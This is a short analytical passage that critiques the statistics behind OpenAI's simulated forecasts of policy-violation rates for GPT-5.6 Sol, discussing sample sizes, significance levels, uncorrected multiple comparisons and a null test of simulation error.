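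Violations are so rare in ordinary conversations that detecting a change in their rate takes very large samples. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast a statistically significant increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. Detecting a change of that size with 80% power would take about 185,000 responses from each model, even at the lenient 10% significance level that OpenAI uses. The only other significant change was a fall in disallowed responses about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI didn't correct for testing several categories, and at the 10% level, about one in ten categories with no real change will appear to have changed.

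OpenAI also checked the simulation with a version of the null test that Kaplan uses. It simulated GPT-5.5 on conversations that GPT-5.5 had answered and compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. The simulated rate for a typical category was off by a factor of 1.2, and rarer categories had larger errors, mostly consistent with chance. A forecast 1.4-fold increase is therefore not far above the typical error, although errors common to both models' simulations should partly cancel.
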